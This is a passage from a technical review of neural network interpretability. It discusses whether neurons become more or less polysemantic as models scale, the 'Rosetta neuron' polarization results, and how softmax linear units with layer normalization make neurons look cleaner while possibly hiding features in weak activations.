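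These numbers are uncertain. Every reported score for times is close to a multiple of 1/41, which suggests a test set with only 41 such questions. If that's right, each model lost only one or two correct answers when the time neurons were removed. By the same reasoning, three of the four changes for agents amount to two or three answers. The results for these models come from single runs, although the researchers found the same pattern for agents in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, with five runs each.

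The same problem with proportions arises here, because Griffiths and Musolesi selected up to 20 neurons per layer regardless of width, which is up to 4% of a layer in the smallest model but less than 1% in the largest. Training after the removal also let the models compensate, which is probably easier for a model with more neurons left. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a neuron's role in a small model carries over to a larger one, but it doesn't show that larger models have more polysemantic neurons.

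### Why explanation scores fall as models grow

The strongest apparent evidence that neurons become less clean with scale comes from Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 explain neurons in models of different sizes. Atkinson and Feucht report that explanation scores "plummet" as the explained model grows.

This may be because neurons in larger models mix more features or represent subtler ones, or because the explainer was too weak.

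The main evidence for mixing is the experiment on one layer of GPT-2 XL, where GPT-4 could explain some directions much better than the layer's neurons. Repeating it in models of several sizes would be more useful, because if mixing increases with scale, the gap between directions and neurons should widen.

Two neurons in the largest Pythia model are hard to describe but don't obviously mix unrelated features. One fires on passive verbs, on prepositions next to them, and on past participles in certain constructions. The other fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Neither matches a standard grammatical category, but each seems to follow a fairly coherent rule, which an explainer that sees only 20 passages could easily miss. Gurnee and colleagues don't say whether neurons like these are more common in larger models.

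A weak explainer can't account for the decline by itself, because the same explainer also described the small models' neurons. It would have to do worse on large models, either because their neurons mix more features or because those features are subtler. Scores rose with the explainer's ability, but slowly. The simulator was also worse than people, so some good explanations may have received low scores.

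Larger models also usually have more layers, and OpenAI suspects that later layers are harder to explain. If explanation scores fell with each layer, a 48-layer model would have a lower average score than a 12-layer model even if their first 12 layers scored the same.

Human ratings don't show the same decline. In *Softmax Linear Units*, the share of neurons that evaluators found interpretable in ordinary transformers stayed roughly flat as the models grew. Such ratings are probably biased against large models, so the flat share makes a sharp increase in polysemanticity less likely. Subtler features and a weak explainer together seem a better explanation for most of the decline, though nobody has tested this directly.

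A stronger explainer could help to show whether neurons in larger models score lower because they represent subtler ideas or because they mix unrelated ones. If large models' scores caught up with small models' and each explanation described a single idea, subtlety would be the more likely cause of the original gap. If the scores caught up only because the explanations listed several unrelated things, mixing would be more likely. There seems to be no published rerun of the 2023 size comparison with an explainer from 2025 or 2026.

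The nearest substitute is the data that Liu and colleagues published in 2026 on three newer models. Averaging their figures over the four layers they tested in each model gives:

| Model | Explanation score | Meanings per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.61 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 4.9 |

The scores fall with size, and the largest model's neurons have about twice as many meanings, which is some evidence that larger models' neurons are more polysemantic. But the number of meanings doesn't rise between the two smaller models, and all three models come from different developers, so the jump could be due to something about Llama, the largest, other than its size.

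### Separating size from width, data and training

In the human experiment on image networks, people understood the units of ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 about equally well, and this comparison is the clearest test of width. However, layers that were wide relative to the rest of their network tended to get higher automated scores. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a hint that developers should widen layers rather than add more.

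Width and depth are hard to separate within a network, because later layers are often wider. Average scores started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, then rose steadily before dropping in the last tenth. Some of the apparent benefit of width could therefore come from the wide layers' depth.

The comparison of datasets has a similar weakness, because the training objective changed along with the data. The ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images learned to match images with captions, while the ordinary one learned to predict labels. A benefit from one change could have cancelled harm from the other, so the similar scores don't prove that the amount of data is irrelevant.

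Pythia avoids this problem, but its larger models generally have both more and wider layers. A better test would train several models on the same data, changing only the number of neurons per layer, and then judge a random sample of neurons from each.

### Differences that an average can hide

A network's average score depends on whether it is taken over layers or over units. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues gave every layer the same chance of being sampled, whereas the automated study averaged over all units, so wide layers counted for more. Suppose a network has a layer of 64 units with an average score of 0.7 and a layer of 2,048 units with an average of 0.9. The average over layers is 0.80, but the average over units is 0.89. If larger networks have a larger share of their units in late layers, the average over units can rise with size even if no layer becomes easier to understand.

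Early and late layers can also change in opposite directions, which would leave the overall average almost unchanged. In the two networks that learned from captions, people understood late layers better than early ones, with correlations between depth and score of 0.39 and 0.64. In the versions trained on ImageNet, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.26. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on large datasets may make late layers easier to understand at the expense of early ones.

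Most of the variation among the 835 models came from their least interpretable units, since the best units scored around 0.95 in nearly all of them. Models with the widest range of scores had a distinct group of units just above 0.5, which is close to chance. For example, if 71% of a model's units average 0.90 and the other 29% average 0.55, its overall average is about 0.80, which matches the lowest average in the study. Improving that model would require knowing what those 29% are doing, which can't be learned from the average.

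In language models, the average could also stay the same if the neurons that recur across independently trained models became cleaner while the rest became more mixed.

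## Do shared neurons become cleaner while the rest stay mixed?

Shared neurons probably become cleaner as models grow, but the evidence is indirect. In June 2026, Dravid and colleagues reported that Rosetta neurons, which recur in independently trained models, become more selective with scale, while the other neurons stay unselective or become slightly more mixed. They call this the Neuron Polarization Effect.

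There is good evidence that the number of shared neurons grows more slowly than the network. It is harder to show that these neurons also become cleaner, partly because the method for finding them favours clean ones.

### Finding the same neuron in two models

To compare two language models, Dravid and colleagues:

1. Run the same text through both models. The models may split it into different tokens, so the researchers keep only the boundaries that both share, and average each neuron's activation between them. If one model splits "football" into "foot" and "ball" and the other doesn't, they compare activations over the whole word.
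2. Calculate the Pearson correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other, over about 10 million tokens.
3. Keep a pair of neurons only if each is the other's best match.

They matched models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, from Pythia-160M and OPT-125M up to OPT-30B and Qwen2.5-32B. In vision, they used 50,000 generated images to match image generators with models such as OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2. The largest of these vision models had about 5 billion parameters.

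In both vision models and language models, the number of shared (Rosetta) neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent of about 0.5 to 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has only about three to five times as many shared neurons.

The matching procedure doesn't produce this trend by itself. Untrained networks had very few matches, and large ones had no more than small ones. When the researchers shuffled one trained model's activations, so that the procedure compared responses to different text, only about 20 to 100 matches remained at any size. Loosening the rule to accept near-best matches increased the count but barely changed the exponent.

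These controls don't test whether individual neurons match better than arbitrary directions would. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in their study of universal neurons and found that 4.2% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 small and 1.2% in GPT-2 medium. The share fell, as the power law predicts, but the number of universal neurons also fell, from about 1,500 to about 1,250. But 1.3% of neurons were universal in Pythia-160M, which has as many neurons as GPT-2 small. Since models of the same size can differ this much, we can't infer much about a trend from two GPT-2 models.

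DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is a known exception to the trend and showed no clear power law. Its training includes an extra constraint that keeps some of its internal statistics close to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how features are arranged among neurons.

### Why shared neurons might grow slowly and become cleaner

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model in which features compete for clean neurons, much like the capacity theory described earlier. They rank features by how much each helps the network, and assume that the feature at rank $r$ has importance

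$$w_r = r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

If $\beta = 2$, the tenth most important feature is worth a hundredth as much as the most important one.

Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, which describes the neuron that represents it most cleanly:

$$s_r = \frac{\text{variance in the neuron's activation due to feature } r}{\text{variance due to other features and noise}}$$

At a score of 3, the feature accounts for 75% of the neuron's variance.

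Isolating a feature has diminishing returns. If activations are normally distributed, the information a neuron gives about its feature is proportional to $\log(1+s_r)$. Raising the score $s_r$ from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to this logarithm, but raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.09.

The network also has a fixed budget, because the model assumes that the total variance of the activations is at most proportional to the number of neurons, $N$, and that every neuron has some minimum noise. The isolation scores can therefore add up to at most $\kappa N$, where $\kappa$ is a constant. The network has to solve

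$$\max \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same amount, $\lambda$, for every feature that gets any:

$$\frac{r^{-\beta}}{1+s_r} = \lambda$$

Less important features get less isolation, until at some cutoff rank $r_0$ the score reaches zero. There, $\lambda = r_0^{-\beta}$. Substituting this back gives

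$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0$$

and zero for all less important features. To find the cutoff, we add up the scores, approximating the sum with an integral, and set the total equal to the budget:

$$\kappa N = \frac{r_0^{\beta} - \beta r_0}{\beta - 1} + 1$$

In a large network the term $r_0^\beta$ dominates, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Suppose a neuron is recognizable in another model when its feature's isolation exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The number of shared neurons is then $r_0/(1+\tau)^{1/\beta}$, which grows at the same rate. The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a $\beta$ of about 2 to 1.4.

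The numbers are simple if $\beta = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, because the budget equation becomes $N = (r_0-1)^2$. With a threshold of 3, the model predicts:

| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Features with any isolation | 101 | 1,001 |
| Shared neurons | 50 | 500 |
| Share of all neurons | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Average isolation of features with a shared neuron | 197 | 1,997 |
| Isolation left over, per other neuron | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

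The larger network has ten times as many shared neurons, and they are about ten times as clean by this measure. The isolation left for all the other features also grows tenfold, but it is divided among a hundred times as many neurons, so the average isolation per neuron falls even though no feature becomes less isolated.

The power law isn't a strong test of this theory, because nobody has measured $\beta$ independently and a suitable choice of $\beta$ can produce any exponent between 0 and 1. In simulations by Dravid and colleagues, their matching procedure recovered the predicted exponents. However, they built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated networks, so the simulations test the matching procedure and not whether real networks allocate neurons this way.

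The theory also assumes that a network has more features than neurons, however large it becomes. To support this assumption, Dravid and colleagues cite *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, which takes superposition as a starting point and defines it relative to the model's width, not its number of MLP neurons.

The power law doesn't depend on the assumption that there are more features than neurons. In the table, a network with a million neurons isolates only 1,001 features, so it would have the same 500 shared neurons if there were only 2,000 features. The simulations support this, since the exponents barely changed when there were half as many features as neurons. The other neurons have to mix features if there are more features than neurons, but with only 2,000 features, most of those neurons could be idle or redundant. The slow growth of shared neurons therefore isn't evidence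 that the rest are polysemantic.

### Selectivity for output tokens

For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how selectively each neuron affects the next token. Every token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector, which the model compares with the final residual stream to decide how likely that token is. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity $c_v$ between a neuron's output weights and the vector for each token $v$, then the excess kurtosis of these similarities:

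$$K = \frac{\text{mean of } (c_v - \bar{c})^4}{\left(\text{mean of } (c_v - \bar{c})^2\right)^2} - 3$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average similarity. $K$ is 0 for a normal distribution and large if a neuron strongly promotes or suppresses a few tokens and barely affects the rest.

In the Pythia models, the average for Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while the average for other neurons fell slightly and stayed near zero. Rosetta neurons in OPT and Qwen2.5 also became more selective by this measure, and the average for other neurons again stayed near zero.

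Some independent evidence supports using kurtosis this way. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) examined neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. The comparison is slightly circular, because these concept neurons are known for the coherent sets of tokens they promote. But disabling them also made the models worse at producing knowledge about the concepts, so their link to the concepts doesn't rest only on the token lists.

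Kurtosis doesn't measure whether the tokens are related. Suppose a neuron promotes 50 tokens equally in a vocabulary of 50,000 and has no effect on the others. Its excess kurtosis is 995 whether the tokens are 50 animal names or 25 animal names and 25 car parts. A neuron that equally promotes just five unrelated tokens has an excess kurtosis of 9,995.

Kurtosis may also rise with width even if neurons don't change what they promote. Cosine similarities between unrelated vectors in $d$ dimensions vary around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is 0.036 for Pythia-160M, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, and 0.016 for Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096. Suppose a neuron in each model has a similarity of about 0.2 with the same 50 tokens. Its excess kurtosis would be about 0.9 in the smaller model and about 20 in the larger one, because the background variation is smaller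 there. A neuron that promotes no specific tokens would have excess kurtosis near zero in both models. Real token vectors aren't random, so the actual effect could be smaller, but it could widen the gap between the two kinds of neuron without any neuron becoming cleaner.

Depth might matter too, since Avrahamy and colleagues found that high kurtosis was concentrated in the middle and final layers of OLMo-2. An early neuron that cleanly detects a phrase for later layers to use may have no obvious effect on the output vocabulary, and would score low. Dravid and colleagues averaged over layers, but a shift of Rosetta neurons towards later layers probably doesn't explain the trend, because they found no consistent pattern across model sizes in where these neurons appeared. In Pythia-6.9B, they were concentrated in early layers.

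### GPT-5.4's judgements of image neurons

Vision models have no output vocabulary, so Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to judge neurons in OpenCLIP. For each neuron, they gave it the 20 images with the highest average activation, along with maps of where the neuron fired, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. They tested five sets of 100 Rosetta neurons and five sets of 100 other neurons at each model size.

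The share of Rosetta neurons judged monosemantic rose with model size, while the share of other neurons judged monosemantic fell. The same happened in DINOv2 and the image generators. This is better evidence of polarization than kurtosis, because GPT-5.4 had to consider whether the images had something in common.

The judgements are still imperfect. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 saw a neuron's top 20 images, then predicted which of ten new images would activate it. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the test was easy, because the new images were either among those that activated the neuron most strongly or from the half that activated it least. As with the psychophysics test, GPT-5.4 could score well even on a polysemantic neuron.

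GPT-5.4's judgements, like people's, depended on how many examples it saw. It judged fewer neurons monosemantic when it saw more images, though the gap between the two groups stayed about the same from 2 to 50 images. Even 50 images are a tiny fraction of 50,000, so this doesn't rule out other features that activate a neuron more weakly.

The researchers also used a different image generator at each size, pairing larger vision models with larger generators. If larger generators produce clearer pictures, that could make neurons look more coherent. However, the Rosetta neurons and the others were judged on images from the same generators, so clearer pictures can't easily explain why the two groups' scores moved in opposite directions.

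### Code, mathematics and a JavaScript neuron

Dravid and colleagues expected larger models to have shared neurons for more specialized features, because less important features make the cutoff in larger models. For each Pythia model, they took the 20 passages that most activated each Rosetta neuron and divided each kind of text's share of those passages by its share of the dataset. Code makes up 12% of the dataset's tokens, so if 24% of the passages were code, code would score 2.

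Among the shared neurons, code and mathematics were increasingly overrepresented in larger models, while ordinary prose and conversation became less common. Random samples of 1,000 other neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture and amount of data, so the larger ones hadn't seen more code. Qwen2.5 showed a similar trend. This fits the theory, although specialized neurons can still be polysemantic, as in image networks.

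The researchers also tested whether one neuron could be used to find all the JavaScript in a collection of functions in six programming languages. They chose a Rosetta neuron in layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B because the passages that most activated it in Pythia's training mixture were JavaScript. Then they ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and took about 16 million tokens from the top, matching the amount of JavaScript in the collection. For comparison, they chose a non-Rosetta neuron in the same layer by the same rule.

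They trained GPT-2 XL, which had seen little code, on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript (lower means better predictions):

| Selection | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| All the JavaScript | 1.00 | 3.01 |

Before this training, the perplexity was 6.73.

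The Rosetta neuron distinguishes JavaScript from the other five languages almost perfectly. The non-Rosetta neuron also fires on a lot of PHP, although its strongest activations had suggested that it detected JavaScript. But the experiment compares only one neuron of each kind and tests them only on code, so the Rosetta neuron could also fire on something in ordinary prose.

### Does matching select clean neurons?

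Dravid and colleagues' own theory implies that matching favours clean neurons. If two models isolate a feature equally well, with score $s$, and mix in other features independently, the correlation between their neurons is

$$\rho = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

This is 0.9 if $s$ is 9 but only 0.33 if $s$ is 0.5. Neurons that mostly represent one feature are therefore easier to match, so it isn't surprising that Rosetta neurons are cleaner than others at any given model size. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that universal neurons in GPT-2 looked unusually monosemantic.

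As Rosetta neurons become a smaller share of larger models, this selection effect could also make them look cleaner. Suppose cleanliness follows the same bell curve in small and large models, and matching always picks the cleanest neurons. If the share of matched neurons fell from 10% to 4%, their average cleanliness would rise from 1.75 to 2.15 standard deviations above the network's mean, even though the distribution hadn't changed.

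But the remaining neurons would also seem to improve slightly, from about 0.2 standard deviations below the mean to 0.09 below, because selection would remove fewer of the best neurons from that group. Dravid and colleagues instead found a decline in the remaining neurons, most clearly in the vision models. Selection can therefore explain part of the rise among shared neurons, but not this decline.

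The matching rule can also put clean neurons in the wrong group. Each neuron can have only one partner, so if one model has three nearly identical detectors for a word and the other has one, at least two of the three are left unmatched. A clean neuron for a feature that the other model never learned is also left unmatched, so a non-Rosetta neuron isn't necessarily polysemantic. And if some regularity in the data leads two models to mix the same features, the method will match polysemantic neurons.

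Rosetta neurons are probably not just an artifact of the matching method. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and that disabling them significantly raised the model's loss. The study didn't test whether they become cleaner with scale.

The polarization result seems to have no independent replication or published reply yet. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the related claim that larger models separate human concepts more cleanly, but it covers models the company designed to be interpretable, so it provides little evidence about neurons in ordinary models. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the evidence that text and image models converge on the same representations depends heavily on how researchers test for it. They compared whole representations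 rather than individual neurons, but their finding is still a reason to check whether the Rosetta results hold with other data and matching rules.

### How averages can stay flat while clean neurons multiply

Polarization could explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found no improvement with scale in the average unit, while other researchers keep finding strikingly clean neurons in large models. Here is an invented example, in which the larger network has ten times as many neurons:

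| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Clean share of these | 60% | 80% |
| Other neurons | 9,000 | 96,000 |
| Clean share of these | 30% | 29% |
| Clean share of all neurons | 33% | 31% |

The number of clean shared neurons rises from 600 to 3,200, so a search for a good detector is much more likely to succeed. But the overall fraction of neurons that are clean falls slightly, because almost all the added neurons are not shared.

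A random sample would probably miss both changes. Zimmermann and colleagues tested 84 neurons in each vision model. A random sample of that size would include about eight shared neurons in the smaller network and three in the larger one. The sampling error in the overall share would be about five percentage points, more than twice the difference between the networks. To detect polarization, researchers have to sample shared neurons separately, as Dravid and colleagues did.

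## What did softmax linear units change, and what did they hide?

Softmax linear units (SoLU) raised the share of neurons that looked clean to people who examined them briefly from about 35% to about 60% in language models with up to 40 layers. But SoLU probably pushed other features into weak activations, where researchers can easily overlook them.

The scaling trends described so far come from networks that were not designed to have monosemantic neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues changed the activation function to encourage features to line up with neurons. They trained models with up to 50 billion parameters this way.

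### How SoLU makes neurons compete

In most transformers, a neuron's output depends only on its own input. The usual activation function, GeLU, is approximately

$$\text{GeLU}(x) \approx x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$$

where the sigmoid is close to 1 for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which divides a total weight of 1 among all the neurons in the layer:

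$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

A neuron with a large input takes most of the weight and leaves little for the others. If a layer of four neurons has inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), its outputs are about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). This cuts the large inputs by about half and the small ones by 98%. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls this competitive inhibition.

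SoLU therefore penalizes a network for spreading a feature over several neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have a length of 4. SoLU turns the first into (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 1, so the feature with its own neuron comes out almost four times as strong.

SoLU also makes it harder for two features to share a neuron. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and cats and cars each add 2 to the input of one neuron while the other three have inputs of 0. That neuron outputs 1.42 for either feature alone but 3.79 for both together, a third more than the sum of the separate responses. A ReLU would output 2 and 4. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues, 2025) calls this overreacting and says it makes it harder for a network to separate features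 that occur together.

The softmax suppresses a neuron's output more in a wider layer. If all the other inputs are 0, a neuron outputs half its input when that input is 1.1 in a layer of four neurons, or 8.3 in a layer of 4,096.

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but it hurt performance badly. SoLU models performed about as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models.

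### What the added normalization lets through

Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalization between the SoLU and the layer's output weights. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{standard deviation of } x}$$

(In practice it also applies a learned scale and shift, and adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Here is what the two steps do to a feature with its own neuron and to a weaker feature spread over two:

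| | Feature in one neuron | Feature in two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Softmax weights | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (0.37, 0.37, 0.13, 0.13) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) |
| Length after SoLU | 3.79 | 0.52 |
| After normalization | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Length after normalization | 2 | 2 |

After SoLU, the first vector is about seven times as long as the second. Normalization then gives both a length of 2, because it gives any vector of $n$ activations a length of $\sqrt{n}$ unless the activations are all equal. The spread-out feature therefore reaches the residual stream, and every later layer, at full strength.

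The researchers interpreted the activations before normalization. At that stage, the first feature has an activation of 3.79, while the second has two activations of 0.37, which are easy to dismiss as noise.

Normalization doesn't restore every feature that is spread across neurons. SoLU turns (1, 1, 1, 1), the paper's example of a distributed feature, into four activations of 1/4. Normalization then subtracts the mean, which leaves all four at zero. This matters little in practice, since a feature is unlikely to activate thousands of neurons equally.

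A more important exception occurs when another feature strongly activates a neuron of its own. Suppose the layer's inputs are (4, 1, 1, 0), where one feature activates the first neuron and another is spread over the next two. After SoLU and normalization, the two weak neurons are only 0.03 above the fourth, compared with 2 when their feature was present alone.

This fits Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that SoLU creates two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the rest have a large effect only when none of those features is active.

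Normalization also cancels part of SoLU. The softmax divides every activation in the layer by the same total, and multiplying all the activations by a constant doesn't change the result of normalization. So

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

Researchers could train a model with the simpler function $x \cdot e^x$ and get the same behaviour, ignoring rounding, because dividing by the softmax total only changes the activations that people look at.

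The neurons still compete, because one large activation raises the standard deviation that divides all the others. Normalization after an ordinary GeLU would also cause some competition. For the inputs (4, 1, 1, 0), the normalized outputs of the weak neurons would be 0.55 above that of the silent one with GeLU, but only 0.03 above it with SoLU, because SoLU's exponential increases the contrast between strong and weak activations.

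With normalization, SoLU barely affected performance or training speed. Elhage and colleagues trained SoLU models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters and worked out how large an ordinary model would need to be to reach the same loss. That size was always within 5% of the SoLU model's actual size. They hadn't tuned any training settings for SoLU, so tuning might improve its performance slightly. Training was less than 1% slower.

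Results on seven sets of test questions were also similar overall. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. We might expect worse trivia recall if SoLU left less room for rare features, but one such difference across seven tests isn't strong evidence.

### How many more neurons looked clean

To test whether SoLU made neurons more interpretable, Elhage and colleagues compared ordinary and SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size, evaluators judged 60 random neurons from each model, using the blinded test and the 80% rule described earlier.

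| Layers | Ordinary model | SoLU with normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 16, 24 and 40 | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 | 33% | 42% |

The 64-layer model has 50 billion parameters. Its gap of 9 percentage points corresponds to about five neurons out of 60, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{60} + \frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{60}} \approx 0.088$$

or about 9 points. The gap is therefore only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. In the smaller models, a gap of 25 points is almost three standard errors at each size, and nearly six if the four sizes are pooled.

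It's less clear that SoLU's benefit shrinks at 64 layers, because the difference between a 25-point gap and a 9-point gap is less than two standard errors. There is better evidence that fewer neurons looked interpretable in the largest SoLU model than in the smaller ones, because the drop from about 60% to 42% is about 2.5 standard errors.

The ordinary model's share stayed about the same, so the fall in the SoLU model's share probably isn't only because larger models represent more sophisticated concepts. Elhage and colleagues also suggest that something about training very deep models might weaken SoLU's effect.

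The larger models also ran on several processors, and the researchers split the softmax and the normalization so that each processor handled its own group of neurons. Neurons therefore competed only within their group. In informal experiments, the split didn't seem to affect interpretability much.

The three evaluators each rated about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. The strictest had accepted only half as many ordinary neurons as each of the other two, and by that evaluator's standard SoLU roughly tripled the interpretable share. The same evaluator was also less willing to ignore weak activations, which SoLU shrinks before evaluators see them. Part of the improvement could therefore come from making weak activations less visible.

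To separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers also trained a 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model. Normalization alone may provide some of the benefit, which is plausible because it already makes neurons compete. But with 60 neurons, this model's share is only about 1.4 standard errors from each of the other two, so normalization might also provide all of the benefit or none.

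Elhage and colleagues' later pessimism about judging neurons by their strongest activations applies especially to SoLU, because its design favours clean strong activations.

### What neurons do in early, middle and late layers

SoLU gave researchers a better idea of what kinds of feature to expect in an MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues explored the models informally and found different kinds of neuron at different depths:

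| Layers | What the neurons often do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Turn tokens into meaningful units | "ing" when it completes "Trending"; the word "die" in German; the character "<" in Python code |
| Middle | Represent more abstract ideas | Numbers that count people; clauses that describe music |
| Late | Turn words back into tokens | Fires on "n" and promotes "app", to help write "nappies" |

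Some neurons were very selective. Three early neurons responded to "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none fired on the English word. Another neuron fired on numerals and number words only when they counted people.

Early and late layers often mirrored each other, with early neurons recognizing words made of several tokens and late neurons helping to produce them. The researchers also saw neuron splitting. For example, a small model had one neuron for hexadecimal text (numbers written in base 16), while a larger model had separate neurons for particular characters, such as "3".

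The explanations are most reliable in the one-layer model. A neuron there can affect the output only by directly raising or lowering the scores of possible next tokens, so researchers can compare the text that activates it with the tokens it promotes. One neuron fired on base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits. It promoted tokens that look like random mixtures of capital and lower-case letters, and made common English words less likely. The promoted tokens fit the text that activated the neuron, but they don't rule out a second, weaker trigger.

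The improvement seemed greatest in early layers, but this is an impression from exploring the models, since the blinded results aren't broken down by layer. Before SoLU, the researchers had spent a lot of effort on early MLP neurons in ordinary models and understood almost none of them. The impression also fits the evidence that early layers in the Pythia models are especially polysemantic.

A neuron in an early layer of a SoLU model that seems to detect one word may also respond to unrelated phrases, as the compound-word neurons in Pythia do. SoLU might hide these other responses by weakening them without removing them.

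### The "left/right" neuron before and after normalization

Elhage and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. They looked at passages that activated neurons at many different strengths and compared the activations before and after normalization. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more passages didn't fit the explanation after normalization, especially among the weaker activations.

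One researcher then looked more closely at a single neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially when the words described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fit this pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated passages were much more common when the neuron was measured after normalization than before it.

A token can produce this pattern if no neuron in the layer responds to it strongly. All the SoLU activations are then small, so their standard deviation is small too, and dividing by it makes them much larger. The "left/right" neuron might have a seemingly negligible activation of 0.05 on an unrelated word, but normalization could make it large enough to affect later layers.

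The researcher sorted passages for only one neuron, and he knew which activations came from before normalization and which from after. The researchers say this could have biased the result, but they thought the difference was so striking that it had to be real.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't prove that the network uses the weak activations, because normalization amplifies everything, including noise, when a layer's activations are small. A more direct test would set the weak activations to zero before normalization and measure how much the loss rises. If the loss barely changed, they would probably be noise, but a large rise would mean the network relies on features that researchers miss when they look only at the strong activations.

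Elhage and colleagues suspect that the hidden features are essential to the model's performance and harder to study than they would be in an ordinary model. They worry that someone who looks only at the SoLU activations might mistakenly think they understand every feature. They still consider SoLU an improvement overall because it made many features easier to find.

That seems right for someone looking for individual features. But SoLU may make things worse for someone who needs to know that a neuron does nothing else, because it weakens the evidence of other features more than it weakens their effects.

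Automated methods can also miss features that appear only in weak activations. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) describes neurons in a six-layer SoLU model, with 3,072 neurons per layer, by finding the token sequences that activate them. It starts from the 20 passages that activate each neuron most strongly, so it will probably miss these features.

### Is the recovery of performance evidence for superposition?

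Performance fell when SoLU penalized spreading features over neurons, and recovered when normalization made spreading them possible again. This is what we'd expect if the models had more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues describe the recovery as the first real evidence for superposition over other explanations of polysemanticity, though they call it circumstantial.

The argument is fairly effective against one alternative explanation, also raised in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the network has merely rotated perpendicular features away from the neurons. If that were the only cause of polysemanticity, SoLU needn't have hurt performance, because the network could have rotated the features back, giving each its own neuron, without losing any. Training might not have found this solution, although SoLU strongly favored it.

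A more serious problem is that SoLU on its own also suppresses clean features. If ten features are active at once, each with its own neuron and the same large input, the softmax divides its weight equally among the ten neurons, so each is about a tenth as strong as it would be alone. Normalization raises this ratio to about a third, because the ten activations share a vector of fixed length and $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$.

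Without normalization, the strength of a clean feature depends heavily on how many other features are active. This could hurt performance even in a network with no superposition, and normalization would recover some of the lost performance. This dependence might also explain why SoLU alone hurt larger models more, if they have more features active at once.

Normalization could also have helped by making the models easier to train, which is why the researchers first added it, before they came to believe that it lets superposition through. In *NormFormer*, Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) added normalization at the same point in ordinary GeLU transformers, along with several other changes. They argue that such changes even out the size of the training updates across layers. In a 125-million-parameter model, removing this normalization while keeping the other changes raised perplexity from 15.88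 to 16.14.

That benefit is small compared with what SoLU's recovery requires. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the rise corresponds to a loss increase of

$$\ln\frac{16.14}{15.88} \approx 0.016$$

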